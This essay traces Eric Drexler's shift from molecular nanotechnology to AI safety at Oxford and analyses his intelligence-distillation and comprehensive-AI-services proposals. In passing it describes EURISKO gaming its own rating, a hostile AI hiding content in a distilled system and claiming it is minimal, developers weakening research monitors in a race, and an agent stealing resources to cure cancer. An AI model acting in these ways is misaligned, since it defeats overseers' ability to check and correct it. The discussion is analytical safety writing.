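In November 2013, McCray, who had just written a history with Drexler as a main character, compared him to a Communist Party member who falls into disfavour, vanishes, and reappears after political rehabilitation. "What could be more Establishment than Oxford?" he asked. McCray thought the move fitted Drexler's old habit of attaching himself to elite universities without becoming a professor. He also noticed Drexler's essays in *The Guardian*, his TEDx appearances and his switch from "nanotechnology" to "atomically precise manufacturing".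 He did not mention AI, so if Drexler was already changing fields, McCray had missed it, though he was well placed to notice.

### The winter of 2014–15

On 4 December 2014 Drexler gave a talk at FHI on how people might use superintelligent problem-solvers safely. Sandberg suggested that he write a brief summary, which grew into the 17-page *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. Drexler proposed reducing an AI to its ability to learn and then controlling what it learns. He wrote for readers who already knew *Superintelligence*, and he addressed a problem from that book, in which AI begins to improve itself before anyone has worked out how to control the result.

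Seven weeks after the talk, on 23 January 2015, Drexler met Nick Beckstead and Dario Amodei of Open Philanthropy. Beckstead was a research analyst there, and Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was a scientific adviser. Beckstead had spoken with Drexler before about APM and what a donor might do about it, according to *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor, Oxford Martin Programme* (2014), a page on the website of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. The January meeting was part of the same investigation. Although Drexler was by then writing a paper on superintelligence, they spent most of the time on molecular machinery.

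Open Philanthropy's published notes mention AI only briefly. AI safety already had a technical research agenda, while the safe development of APM had none. Both technologies raised questions about which jobs people would still do. APM might also change AI by making computing very cheap.

### The link through computing power

Drexler told Beckstead and Amodei that APM could produce arrays of billions of processors at extremely low cost. Each processor would run at 1 gigahertz, fill a few cubic microns and draw less than a microwatt. A billion of them would take up less space than a grain of rice but could draw up to a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. This is why he named cooling as the main limit on large, fast arrays. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that APM could cut the power needed for a given amount of computing roughly a millionfold.

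A million is about twenty doublings. If chip efficiency doubles every two years, ordinary progress takes about forty years to achieve the same gain.

He added that such devices might conceivably approach the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. The processors he described would not need to come close to it. A processor running on a microwatt at a gigahertz uses a millionth of a billionth of a joule per step, about 350,000 times the limit for a single bit at room temperature, though each step would involve many bits, which reduces the margin. His estimate therefore doesn't obviously break any physical law, but it is as untested as his other figures for APM.

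Computing power was important in forecasting when AI would arrive. In a 1997 paper, Bostrom approached the question by asking when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI, and his answer was some time between 2004 and 2024. Anyone who reasoned this way and also expected APM would have to expect that APM could bring AI on abruptly. That makes it easier to believe Drexler's claim that he began worrying about AI when he began studying molecular machines, as does the title of his doctoral thesis, which ends with "applications to computation".

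The link explains much less about what he did in 2014. By then machine learning was advancing quickly on ordinary silicon chips, and APM had not produced any processors, so people had good reason to study AI whether or not they believed in nanofactories.

### From visitor to research fellow

Drexler continued to work on APM after he began working on AI. On 28 January 2016, he and Sonia Trigueros, who worked on nanomedicine, gave a lecture in Oxford titled *Nanotechnology: the big picture*. By then he was a Senior Visiting Fellow of the Martin School, whose grant to the Future Technology programme had ended in 2015.

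His work for the rest of that year was just as mixed. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) says he was developing a model in which AI improves through the automation of research and development, and presented it to several research groups in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also says he helped lead an international workshop in Cambridge on how to bring about APM. He took part in another workshop, on biological engineering, and was finishing a paper with Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord on why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. He seems to have been a generalist at FHI, as many of its researchers were.

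AI took up more of his time in 2017. In the first quarter he was drafting documents on AI safety for limited circulation, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (2017). By the second quarter FHI was listing him with its AI safety researchers. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) mentions a technical collaboration on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a machine-learning system, and a planned publication on "AI services", the first sign of the 2019 report. In the third quarter, FHI reported, he gave an overview of APM at a conference in Bristol and joined a series of seminars with DeepMind, where he was due to present his AI work before the end of the year.

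Drexler evidently gave the presentation at DeepMind, because he described it in his London talk a year later. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had told him there that people who worry about AI tend to imagine superintelligence without common sense. Drexler said that he had given much the same talk at OpenAI and FHI and to the Bay Area rationalists, a community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The collection of documents had reached 30,000 words after two years of work, which agrees with FHI's account of when he started. He had an office across the hall from Bostrom and, to his surprise, an Oxford card marked "philosophy".

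On 3 January 2019 he presented the argument at a workshop in Puerto Rico, with slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. The Future of Humanity Institute published the full report that month. Drexler later pointed out that OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, appeared a month afterwards. In 2021 he wrote another technical report for the institute, on a language for intelligent machines, which is listed as *QNRs* in the institute's *Archived Papers*.

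Drexler came to Oxford as the guest of a programme on future technology in general and later became a Senior Research Fellow at FHI, though it is unclear when. An undated profile, Effective Altruism's *Eric Drexler*, gives his full title as Senior Research Fellow for the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans, technical AI safety researchers at FHI, held fellowships under the same initiative.

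After FHI closed in 2024, he stayed in Oxford. He is now a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he studies how advanced AI will affect relations between states. He advises the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a team inside FHI. Forethought's *Eric Drexler* also lists him as a research affiliate. The start dates of these posts are not public, and some may overlap with his last years at FHI. GovAI's *Eric Drexler* describes his current work as covering both AI and his first subject, molecular nanotechnology.

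### Why he moved

The most likely explanation is that Drexler's old worry about AI became his job because he was working among people who had just made it their main subject. He was returning to an earlier interest, but his work did change direction, over about three years from the talk of December 2014.

His concern is well documented from 1986 onwards, but it can't explain the timing. If his memory of 1990 is right, he had ideas about AI safety and one of the founders of AI encouraged him to publish them, but he left them unpublished for a quarter of a century. Something else must have changed around 2014.

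FHI's interests best fit the date of Drexler's move to AI. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Drexler gave his talk in December of that year. The resulting paper starts from Bostrom's problem, and Drexler wrote it because a colleague at FHI asked him to. FHI's researchers also received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, in that non-profit's first round of AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy gave FHI general grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The Martin School programme, which had covered nanotechnology alongside AI, lost its funding in 2015. There is no evidence that money decided Drexler's move, and he gave his first AI talk before most of it arrived. But after 2015, FHI could much more easily support someone who worked on AI than someone who worked only on nanofactories.

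Drexler himself gives most weight to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. In the London talk he said that people used to have no advanced AI to look at, so they started from human beings and abstracted until they had a perfectly rational agent with goals. Now, he said, they could look at the systems companies were building and how they built them. This must have been a welcome change, since in nanotechnology he had never had a working machine to point to apart from those in living cells.

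But deep learning seems to have shaped his second approach to AI more than his first. In the 2015 paper, he cites it mainly to show that current practice already separates knowledge from the ability to learn. Otherwise he reasons about an opaque, self-improving AI much like Bostrom's. His argument from how AI research works does not appear in FHI's reports until 2016. Deep learning is therefore a good explanation for the 2019 report but a weaker one for the 2014 talk.

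Hostility to Drexler's work on nanotechnology may have driven him out of the field. McCray quotes the physicist Richard Jones, who said in 2006 that Drexler had become "the name that can't be spoken in polite society". Drexler himself remarked in 2018 that advanced nanotechnology had become harder to talk about than advanced AI.

His time at Oxford complicates this. He gave public talks on nanotechnology at the university in 2011, 2014 and 2016, and he was still speaking about APM in Bristol in 2017, when most of his work was on AI. He could find an audience for APM, but he had no laboratories building it and no growing field of researchers to join. His poor standing among nanotechnologists may well explain why he welcomed a place at Oxford in 2011, as McCray thought, but it is a weaker explanation for why he started writing about AI three years later.

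## Automated engineering, from molecular machines to AI research

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler predicted that machines would take over engineering design. In his 2019 report for FHI, he made much the same prediction about the engineering of AI itself.

### Technical and social AI

The prediction comes in the chapter "Thinking Machines", which still uses examples from the early 1980s in the book's anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006). Drexler divided AI into two sorts. Technical AI deals with the physical world and leads towards automated engineering and scientific research. Social AI deals with human minds and leads towards a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

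One system might have both technical ability and the ability to pass for human. But Drexler expected technical AI to have more effect on the pace of technology, and he thought it might also be easier to build. A machine could design good pumps without imitating human knowledge and ways of thinking, which it would have to do to pass for human.

In his view, automated engineering had already begun. Engineers were using computers to draw designs and calculate how a part would respond to heat or stress. Programs called silicon compilers could turn a description of a chip's function into a layout ready for the factory, with little or no human help. But all these programs relied on knowledge that people had gathered and coded by hand, and they learned nothing from one design that would help with the next.

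His example of something better was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose what to try. It rated them by their results and used some of them to propose new ones. In 1981 Lenat gave it the 200 pages of rules for a futuristic naval war game, along with a battle simulator. It designed fleets all night and tested them against each other, and in the morning Lenat threw out the weak designs and helped it along. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. Other players laughed at the fleet, which then won the national tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet. When the organisers said they would cancel the contest if he won a third time, Lenat withdrew.

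EURISKO also had a fault that present-day AI developers would recognise. One of its rules reached the highest possible rating by getting itself credited with a share of every valuable discovery, and Lenat had to add rules to remove such parasites. Drexler treated this as a nuisance a good programmer could handle, but it shows how a program that judges its own methods can learn to score well without doing anything useful.

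He expected engineers to work with machines much as Lenat did. An engineer would type in goals and draw rough sketches, and the system would refine the designs, test them in simulation and offer alternatives. Over time, he wrote, the engineer would "simply propose goals and then sort among good solutions". Eventually the software would produce bold new designs without help.

### How automated design would speed itself up

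Drexler expected automated engineering and the assembler, his programmable molecular machine, to advance each other. AI would help design molecular machines, including many that nobody could build yet. Once assemblers existed, they could quickly build the machines already designed, along with far faster computers. AI running on those computers would then do the next round of design much faster.

Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and experimental switches already responded a hundred million times faster than synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. From this, Drexler estimated that an electronic device built like a brain would think about a million times faster than a brain. He pictured it as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing 15 megawatts and heating three tons of water to boiling every minute. In ten seconds, it would do as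 much work as a human engineer does in a year.

The arithmetic is right, since ten million seconds is about 2,800 hours, or nearly 350 eight-hour days. But the argument assumes that engineering would go a million times faster if engineers could think a million times faster, which is doubtful because engineers also have to build things and see whether they work.

Drexler saw this problem and gave two answers. Assemblers would make objects to exact specifications, so the objects' behaviour would be easier to calculate and engineers would need fewer experiments. Nanomachines could also build small pieces of apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. Technology would then advance rapidly and stop only at the limits set by natural law.

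Both answers, and the loop as a whole, depend on assemblers. In this account, AI improves mainly through better hardware. Drexler said little about machines doing the work of AI researchers, and he admitted that programming genuine AI would take new science, which put it beyond firm prediction. As a fallback, he proposed using molecular tools to copy the structure of the brain cell by cell, which would not require anyone to understand how thinking works. Twenty years later, in his preface to the anniversary edition, he wrote that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence still depended on new ideas.

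### AI research as a list of tasks

The new ideas came with deep learning. By the time Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence*, programs already did parts of an AI researcher's job, and he based his argument on them.

The argument starts from the assumption that advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks, so if the assumption holds, advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

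This argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI can do all human work, and a reader who doubts that has no reason to accept the conclusion. The argument is more useful for what it implies about how AI research could be automated. Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of loosely connected jobs such as designing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network structures and designing chips. None of these jobs requires a system that can do everything, so researchers can hand them over to AI one at a time, and each job they hand over helps with the rest.

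By 2017 researchers had used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to find better structures for neural networks and better procedures for training them. In his 2018 London talk, Drexler told a story about hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training a network. A senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing them would require human judgement. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind then published a paper in which a program chose hyperparameters better than people did.

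People still had to define what these programs searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a 1966 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, and the usual version has come to involve a single AI agent that repeatedly redesigns itself. Drexler described an intelligence explosion without such an agent, in which a better algorithm from one project becomes a tool or component in the next, as already happens among human researchers.

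Drexler had two reasons for thinking this the more direct route. First, putting the research process inside a self-improving agent doesn't make it simpler. The agent would need all the same machinery for developing AI, and would also have to hold it together and act on its own. Second, a program that can redesign itself can, by definition, build AI systems, and in the usual story it can do this before it has the broader skills it would need to seize power. Its developers would therefore have an excellent tool for building AI before they had a dangerous agent, and could use the tool in ordinary development.

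The second reason shows what developers could do, but it is less certain whether they would choose to do it. Their choice depends a good deal on whether one integrated system would outperform separate ones, which Drexler and his critics disagreed about.

Drexler wrote that AI development could reach a pace with "no obvious limits", and that ordinary dangers such as criminal misuse and economic disruption might come sooner than people expected.

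But piecemeal automation may take longer to have this effect than he suggested. If half the work of a research project becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes only twice as fast. If 90 per cent becomes instantaneous, it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, when few human tasks are left. Drexler thought that automating even fairly narrow searches could greatly speed up research, but this is true only where searching took most of the time.

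His three steps also cover only human tasks. AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and these experiments need many chips. In 1986 he at least offered an answer to the problem of slow experiments, but his argument from tasks doesn't include one.

### What "comprehensive AI services" means

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service, such as translating a document or recognising a face in a photograph, typically has a limited result and uses limited resources and time. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is his model of what happens as such services multiply and improve. Together they come to cover, at a superhuman level, practically every task that people want done, including developing new services.

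Without that last part, the model would not describe general intelligence. A fixed collection of services, however large, will fail at the first task nobody foresaw. If the collection includes services that can build other services, it can build a new one for that task. Drexler held that general intelligence is this open-ended ability to develop new abilities.

This explains his remark in London that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Drexler avoided the term because people who use it usually have an agent in mind, and he wanted a name for the general ability that didn't imply an agent. When an audience member asked what he meant by calling the services "asymptotically" comprehensive, he said he was probably abusing the word, and that he meant that the services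 keep covering more tasks and doing them better.

The remark is fair about what the whole collection could eventually do, but it ignores how quickly it could do it. A capable person can start on an unfamiliar problem at once, while in Drexler's model somebody has to commission a new service. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that a system able to pick up new tasks as fast as people do would be more efficient, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. He thought such a system would be the sort of AGI that people usually worry about rather than a service in Drexler's sense.

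Drexler also said that his model was both a description of how AI was developing and a recommendation for developing it safely. He regarded this as good luck, since people more readily adopt safety measures that suit what they are already doing. But it also makes the model harder to test, because if developers build something else, critics and supporters can disagree about whether he predicted wrongly or the developers ignored good advice.

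### One development cycle

Drexler often used translation as an example. Suppose a publisher wants a system to translate chemistry textbooks. In the process he described, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. People say what they want. The publisher describes the books and their readers. An AI service asks about anything that is unclear, and another, which predicts what people would approve of or object to, fills in requirements that nobody thought to mention, such as keeping every safety warning.
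2. Machines design the translator. A development service chooses from a stock of existing components and training methods, and picks the texts to train on and the measure of quality.
3. Machines train and test it. Separate services criticise the design, compare it with rival designs and try to make it fail.
4. People judge the results and decide whether the translator does what they wanted. The version they release can be a fixed piece of software that translates but no longer learns.
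5. Machines collect errors and complaints from every copy in use. A central service uses them to build an upgrade, and people again judge whether it is better.

People could also take part at any other point, but Drexler expected their role to shift from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating performance.

The translator's developers also depend on basic research for better algorithms and training methods. Progress in this research could become explosively fast, because its products can be used to do more research. People would also be slowest by comparison here, so Drexler considered what would happen if they stepped back. He distinguished three roles for them. They can participate by doing some of the work, guide the research by setting its objectives and assessing its results, and monitor it by watching how information flows, where resources go and what the new components can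 do, so that they can step in if something looks dangerous. He argued that only participation has to slow the research down, so people could give it up and keep the other two roles.

He added that basic research needs less supervision than applications do, because an algorithm doesn't do anything in the world until somebody applies it.

This is one of the weaker parts of the report. A program that does AI research needs computers, data and perhaps network access, and it could do harm through any of these before anyone applied its results. Monitors that can stop the research when they detect something worrying will sometimes delay it, and a developer in a race will be tempted to make them less sensitive. Drexler set aside the questions of what kinds of misbehaviour the monitors should look for and how they should respond.

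### The two versions compared

| | 1986 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it has begun | Computer-aided design, silicon compilers, EURISKO | Deep learning, and programs that design neural networks |
| What the machines design | Hardware, from aircraft to molecular machines | AI systems, which then do other work |
| What people do | Propose goals and choose among solutions | Describe tasks and evaluate performance |
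| How AI improves | Assemblers build faster computers for it | AI services improve the methods of building AI |
| Understanding people | A separate and harder branch, social AI | Part of developing any service |
| Where progress ends | At the limits set by natural law | At services that cover practically every task |
| Main worry | A military imbalance, or a "genie machine" that makes whatever someone asks for | What people will choose to do with the services |

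The role Drexler gave people hardly changed between 1986 and 2019. In both versions he also said that AI would advance step by step and that it could help people control AI. He gave the second idea one sentence in 1986 but returned to it repeatedly in 2019. The engineer at a screen also appears again in the 2019 report, in a section on safe design services.

The 2019 version adds services, machine learning and the prediction of human approval, which together remove the division between technical and social AI. In the 1986 chapter, Drexler set social AI aside because he thought a machine could design a jet engine without knowing much about people. By 2019, he wanted development systems that understood ordinary language and could predict what their clients would object to. He suggested training them on news, history, fiction, law and philosophy.

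Language models could hold a convincing conversation before they could do much of an engineer's work, the reverse of the order Drexler had once thought likely. They learned to do both from the same training on human writing.

Drexler dropped the assemblers from the loop, along with the sapphire block and the plan to copy the brain. He no longer needed them, since the report argues that affordable computers might already match the brain's basic capacity. He also lost interest in programs that revise their own rules, such as EURISKO. EURISKO, his favourite example in 1986, was a small version of the self-improving system he later said nobody needed, although Lenat checked its work every morning.

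Drexler first took the idea of automated engineering from AI and chip design and applied it to molecular machines, so it would be misleading to say that he brought it to AI from nanotechnology. Only the assembler-built computer came from nanotechnology, and he left that out of the later version.

### Long-range goals

Research consists of tasks, but someone also has to decide which tasks are worth doing, in what order, and when to give up. In most laboratories, people who keep a goal in mind for years make these decisions. To automate research completely, AI would have to make them too, and a system that could do so looks rather like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

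Ngo made this objection about services in general. He accepted that many of them could be limited and short-sighted, but he thought that a service that allocated the others would need superhuman planning and broad knowledge of the world. Its developers would probably also have to train it to do well over very long periods, or "arbitrarily long episodes", so that it could carry out complex plans and check on them. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

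Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by dividing the overseer into limited services too. This fits what Drexler wrote about medical research. Other writers had imagined an AI agent that is told to cure cancer and steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments to do it. Drexler replied that developers would be unlikely to assign all of cancer research to a single system. Some systems would develop techniques, run experiments or model cells, and others would compare proposals and manage projects. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as laws and institutional rules already require in many cases. In *Drexler on AI risk*, a commentator wrote that it was hard to model clearly how CAIS would handle the cancer example.

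Drexler came closest to answering the objection himself in London, when someone asked at what point services with higher-level goals become agents. He said that many services would be agents, starting with self-driving cars, but that their tasks and goals would be limited. At the highest levels, AI would offer a choice of plans to human decision makers, who wouldn't want to give up their power. He said that strategy unfolds slowly enough for people to make the choice.

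This is a good answer to the claim that a long project needs an agent with a long-range goal. Companies and governments finish projects that outlast most of the people who work on them, and most of those people think only about their own part. A project can also have a definite end even if it lasts for years.

But Drexler's answer keeps people in charge, so the research he describes is not fully automated. If people stopped directing it, something else would have to. Making each service short-lived wouldn't remove the danger, because a planner that runs for one hour can still write a ten-year plan that includes harmful steps. Other services could then carry out the plan piece by piece, even if none of them had a long-range goal. Drexler's safeguard is to have people examine plans before anyone acts on them, with help from AI systems built to find faults. This works as long as the people in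 charge think the review is worth the delay.

Ngo doubted that they would. He argued that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and may end up with a single system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. In his report, though, Drexler argued that competition gives leaders little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. They disagree here about how executives and generals will behave under pressure, which can't be settled by analysing how AI systems work.

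### The forecast so far

About four years after the report, Drexler revisited it in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*. (LLMs are large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text.) He thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He restated the model in the essay, again including AI research and development among the services AI could provide.

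A less favourable assessment, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, came out more than four years after the report. It mainly criticises Drexler for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given its critic the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. In this reading, they would start with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, and automation would not meaningfully speed up AI research until it was widespread.

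The critic acknowledged that Drexler may not have intended this, and Drexler did write that developers would reuse components they had already trained. But he did not foresee that a single model would translate, give advice and write software.

AI research involves a great deal of programming, which was one of the first kinds of skilled work that language models did well. Its automation could therefore begin before the rest of the economy was automated. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

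Drexler was largely right about how AI would reach this point. Automation came piece by piece, and laboratories use their existing models to help build the next ones, which they train, test and release as separate products. AI is improving AI through a development process, much as he predicted, rather than through a single program that rewrites itself.

Drexler was less accurate about agents. His report described them as useful products of AI development but not necessary components of it, yet laboratories now rely on agents to do this work. A developer gives an agent a task, and it plans, writes and runs code, and tries again if the result is poor. Agents can work alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

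Part of the appeal of Drexler's model was that AI research could accelerate without agents at its centre, but the laboratories have put agents there. Drexler could fairly answer that he never said agents would be absent, and that most of these agents have a definite task with a definite end. Still, his case for safety now depends much more on whether developers can keep each agent to its assigned task.

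## Bounded tasks and the design of limited systems

A bounded task has a limited goal, limited resources and limited time. Engineers routinely work this way. For example, a customer orders a pump that will lift a certain amount of water for a certain price, and nobody expects it to do anything else. Drexler built a safety argument on this practice, and in early 2015 he was applying it to both nanofactories and AI.

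### Restricted nanofactories

In his January 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler said the most effective way to stop people from making dangerous things with nanofactories would be to build "restricted" nanofactories, which can make only a narrow range of products. Their builders might carefully widen that range over time.

A nanofactory consists of specialised devices and can make only what its programming language can describe, so a designer could restrict it by leaving out instructions or by leaving out machinery. Leaving out machinery looks much safer, since a clever user may bypass a software lock but can't use a missing tool.

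Drexler thought it would be very difficult to convert a well-designed restricted factory by hand into one that could make weapons. The restricted factory's smallest devices would be tens to hundreds of nanometres across, so rebuilding them would require tools about as capable as a general-purpose nanofactory. Anyone who had such tools would have no reason to convert a restricted factory.

This protection lasts only as long as nobody has a general-purpose factory. Drexler said that ensuring people build only safe factories would be mainly an institutional problem. He thought governments could probably control access to nanofactories much as they do to nuclear weapons, but he saw no effective way, under current policy, to stop somebody from developing one independently. If controls failed, nanofactories could also multiply quickly. He estimated that one a metre across could make the parts for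 another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

Drexler's restricted factory is a closer parallel to his AI work than the general move from assemblers to nanofactories, because he wanted the factory to lack certain abilities altogether. But an AI that learns may acquire abilities nobody intended, which a factory will not do, so he needed a way to control what a restricted AI learns.

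### Making an AI smaller instead of smarter

His answer was "intelligence distillation", the subject of the April 2015 FHI report. Drexler assumed that AI would start to improve itself before anyone could control the result, that nobody could tell what the resulting systems contained, and that people would use them anyway because they were so profitable and useful. He offered distillation as a stopgap that might allow more time for research and let people apply superintelligent problem-solving to the control problem.

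He described AI development as a single operation:

*Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI*

The base AI does the rewriting, the object AI is the one it rewrites, and the metric defines what counts as an improvement. The metric combines a set of tasks that the new AI must be able to perform with a quantity to raise or lower. In the usual story the quantity is smartness:

*Improve(base AI, object AI, [tasks, smarter]) → smarter AI*

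Repeating this step leads to an intelligence explosion. Drexler pointed out that the same operation works with other quantities, including size:

*Improve(base AI, object AI, [tasks, smaller]) → smaller AI*

The new AI now has to meet a set standard on the tasks, but exceeding it brings no benefit, so all remaining effort goes into making the AI smaller. In distillation, the initial AI is both the rewriter and the system being rewritten, and the goal is to reduce description length.

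Drexler wanted the new AI to take its tests after a course of lessons. An AI tested on French without lessons would have to know French already, and the compression would have to preserve that knowledge, whereas an AI that gets lessons first needs only the ability to learn French. With a wide enough range of lessons and tests, the smallest system that passes should be a general learner with very little built-in knowledge.

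Drexler thought an AI that had grown steadily smarter could still build small AIs that start with no knowledge. An AI that can build AI could write a compact program that learns to play chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and writing a compact program that learns in general is the same sort of task. The original AI doesn't have to alter itself to do this.

Drexler's argument depended on AI gaining the ability to improve AI before it became a dangerous agent. If the dangerous agent came first, he wrote, developers could go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy from an earlier, harmless stage, and repeat the development along a different path.

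### Description length

The description length of a thing is the number of bits in the instructions for rebuilding it. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has a very short description, such as "write 10 half a million times". A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The "MDL" in the report's title stands for minimum description length.

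The distilled AI only has to be the most compact one that the initial AI could build with the resources available. Drexler didn't ask for proof that a description was the shortest possible, which in general nobody can give. He suggested measuring length in a high-level programming language with a library of standard algorithms, so that using one of them would add only the few bits of its index number.

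When Drexler returned to the idea in 2019, he called the compact system a "learning kernel" and scored it with a weighted sum, which amounts to:

*cost = a × description length + b × resources used in expanding the kernel*

He gave most of the weight to length. The resources term excludes kernels that are short but impractical to run. For example, "try every possible program until one passes the tests" is a very short description of a learner, but running it would take far too much computing.

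### What compression would remove

Facts take up a lot of storage space. A list of 50,000 eight-letter words needs nearly two million bits if a program stores it letter by letter, even without meanings or grammar. Since a teacher can supply the words later, a system under pressure to be small should leave them out.

A distilled learner also couldn't secretly keep its knowledge of languages, biology or chemistry by working it out again from nothing. Drexler asked whether a system that tried to guess a vocabulary would produce Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, a Mayan language. Vocabularies are accidents of history, as are most of the facts of biology, and chemistry depends on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. He thought the knowledge the learner would have to keep, at least implicitly, falls within mathematics, logic, statistics, computer science and the study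 of systems.

Drexler cited infants as evidence that a general learner can start with so little knowledge. A baby is born knowing no language and may grow up to be a professor. But babies have strong expectations about what languages in general are like, and he expected a distilled learner to need something similar.

Distillation should remove plans against the outside world, as it does vocabulary. A plan to take control of a power station has to contain detailed information about power stations, which doesn't help a system learn in general. Drexler considered the objection that an AI might hide a plan by building it into parts that the learner needs. He replied that distillation could replace those parts with simpler ones that perform the same function, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complicated structure to discard it.

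This reply depends on the AI that does the compressing. If it were hostile, it could deliver a small system with unwelcome content and claim that the system could not be made smaller. Drexler said developers could avoid such an adversarial situation by going back to a harmless checkpoint. In 2019 he also proposed having different systems compete, so that a kernel with unnecessary content would lose to a shorter one.

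The argument is also weaker for goals than for plans, because a goal such as gathering as many resources as possible takes few bits to describe. A tendency to explore might even help a system learn. A distilled learner with either tendency would still know almost nothing about the world, so the danger would depend on what people taught it next.

### Teaching a specialist

In Drexler's scheme, developers first teach the distilled learner how to learn. They then make many copies and teach each one a different subject. One copy might study theorem proving and another the design of computers. A third might study hypersonic aircraft, where the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems all affect one another. Its teachers would leave out politics, geophysics and human language.

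Drexler called this control over inputs "knowledge metering". People who control what information goes into an AI can know what it contains without understanding how the AI stores it.

An intelligent system may infer things it was never told. An aircraft specification, for example, reveals the density of the air at different heights, the strength of gravity and the size of the pilot's seat, from which the system could infer quite a lot about a planet and its inhabitants. Drexler acknowledged this problem, writing that the limits of inference are sometimes clear but can be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when a system has scraps of everyday knowledge about the world.

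In the later report, Drexler called the scope of a system's knowledge fuzzy but bounded. His example was that no system could infer a Wikipedia article from physics taught without any language. He was right about that, since the article depends on what people happened to do and write. But the example is less reassuring about knowledge that doesn't depend on history. Much of chemistry follows from physics in principle, and a system that had worked out enough chemistry could be dangerous without having read anything.

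Drexler proposed further measures to keep a system from accumulating inferences. Developers could start a specialist from the same saved state for every job, so that it carried nothing over. They could also distil it again after its lessons, which would limit its knowledge to what the speciality needs and could remove its ability to learn. And they could restrict its inputs and outputs to the notation of its field, such as equations or engineering specifications. A system could still infer something during a job, but it would have to start again on the next one.

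When it announced the report, the Future of Humanity Institute acknowledged that the range of safe applications was still an open question.

### The engineering system in the appendix

A system specialized in one field can't do much alone, so Drexler expected developers to combine several. In an appendix to the 2015 report, he described how this could work in engineering design, where people already understand fairly well how to divide the labour.

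Suppose a town wants a footbridge. The town's engineer describes it to what Drexler called a "chat-and-sketch bot", which turns ordinary talk and rough drawings into annotated diagrams and tables of requirements. A specification generator then turns these into a formal description of a physical problem, with a span, a load and a limit on how far the bridge may sway. If two requirements conflict, or the budget can't cover the span, a specification explainer puts the problem in a form the bot can present to the engineer.

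The design generators propose bridges, and the evaluators test and score them with the help of a separate physical simulation service. A searcher looks through a catalogue of earlier designs for anything useful. The process repeats until a design scores well enough, and the bot then presents it to the engineer and explains it.

The catalogue lets the system improve with experience even if every component starts each job from the same state. A curator adds designs that are both new and good, and stores them in a general form, such as a truss whose length can vary. A general design takes less space than a list of particular trusses and can be used for more bridges. The system keeps only bridge designs from its past work.

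The division also separates kinds of knowledge. The component that communicates with people doesn't need engineering knowledge about bridges, and the components that design bridges can work without any information about people, except what a specification implies, such as the weight and stride of pedestrians on a footbridge.

Drexler thought there was good reason to expect that engineers could use such a system safely even if it worked at a superintelligent level. But he admitted that somebody could follow his template exactly and still build something unacceptably dangerous. The template doesn't limit what people ask for, and he wrote that finding means to an end is a continuum that includes strategic planning as well as circuit design.

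### Why a design service needs no open-ended goal

In section 26 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler returned to nearly the same system with a broader aim. Many writers on AI risk had described a dangerous question-answering machine as one that can model the outside world, make plans and communicate well with people. A good design service needs all of these abilities to discuss what the client wants, explore possible designs, predict how they would perform and explain its proposals. Because customers will want such a service, Drexler saw no point in hoping that developers would leave these abilities out, and he instead examined what the job consists of.

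| Part of the job | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Talk, sketches and references to earlier designs | An informal description of what the client wants |
| Specification | The informal description | Formal requirements and limits |
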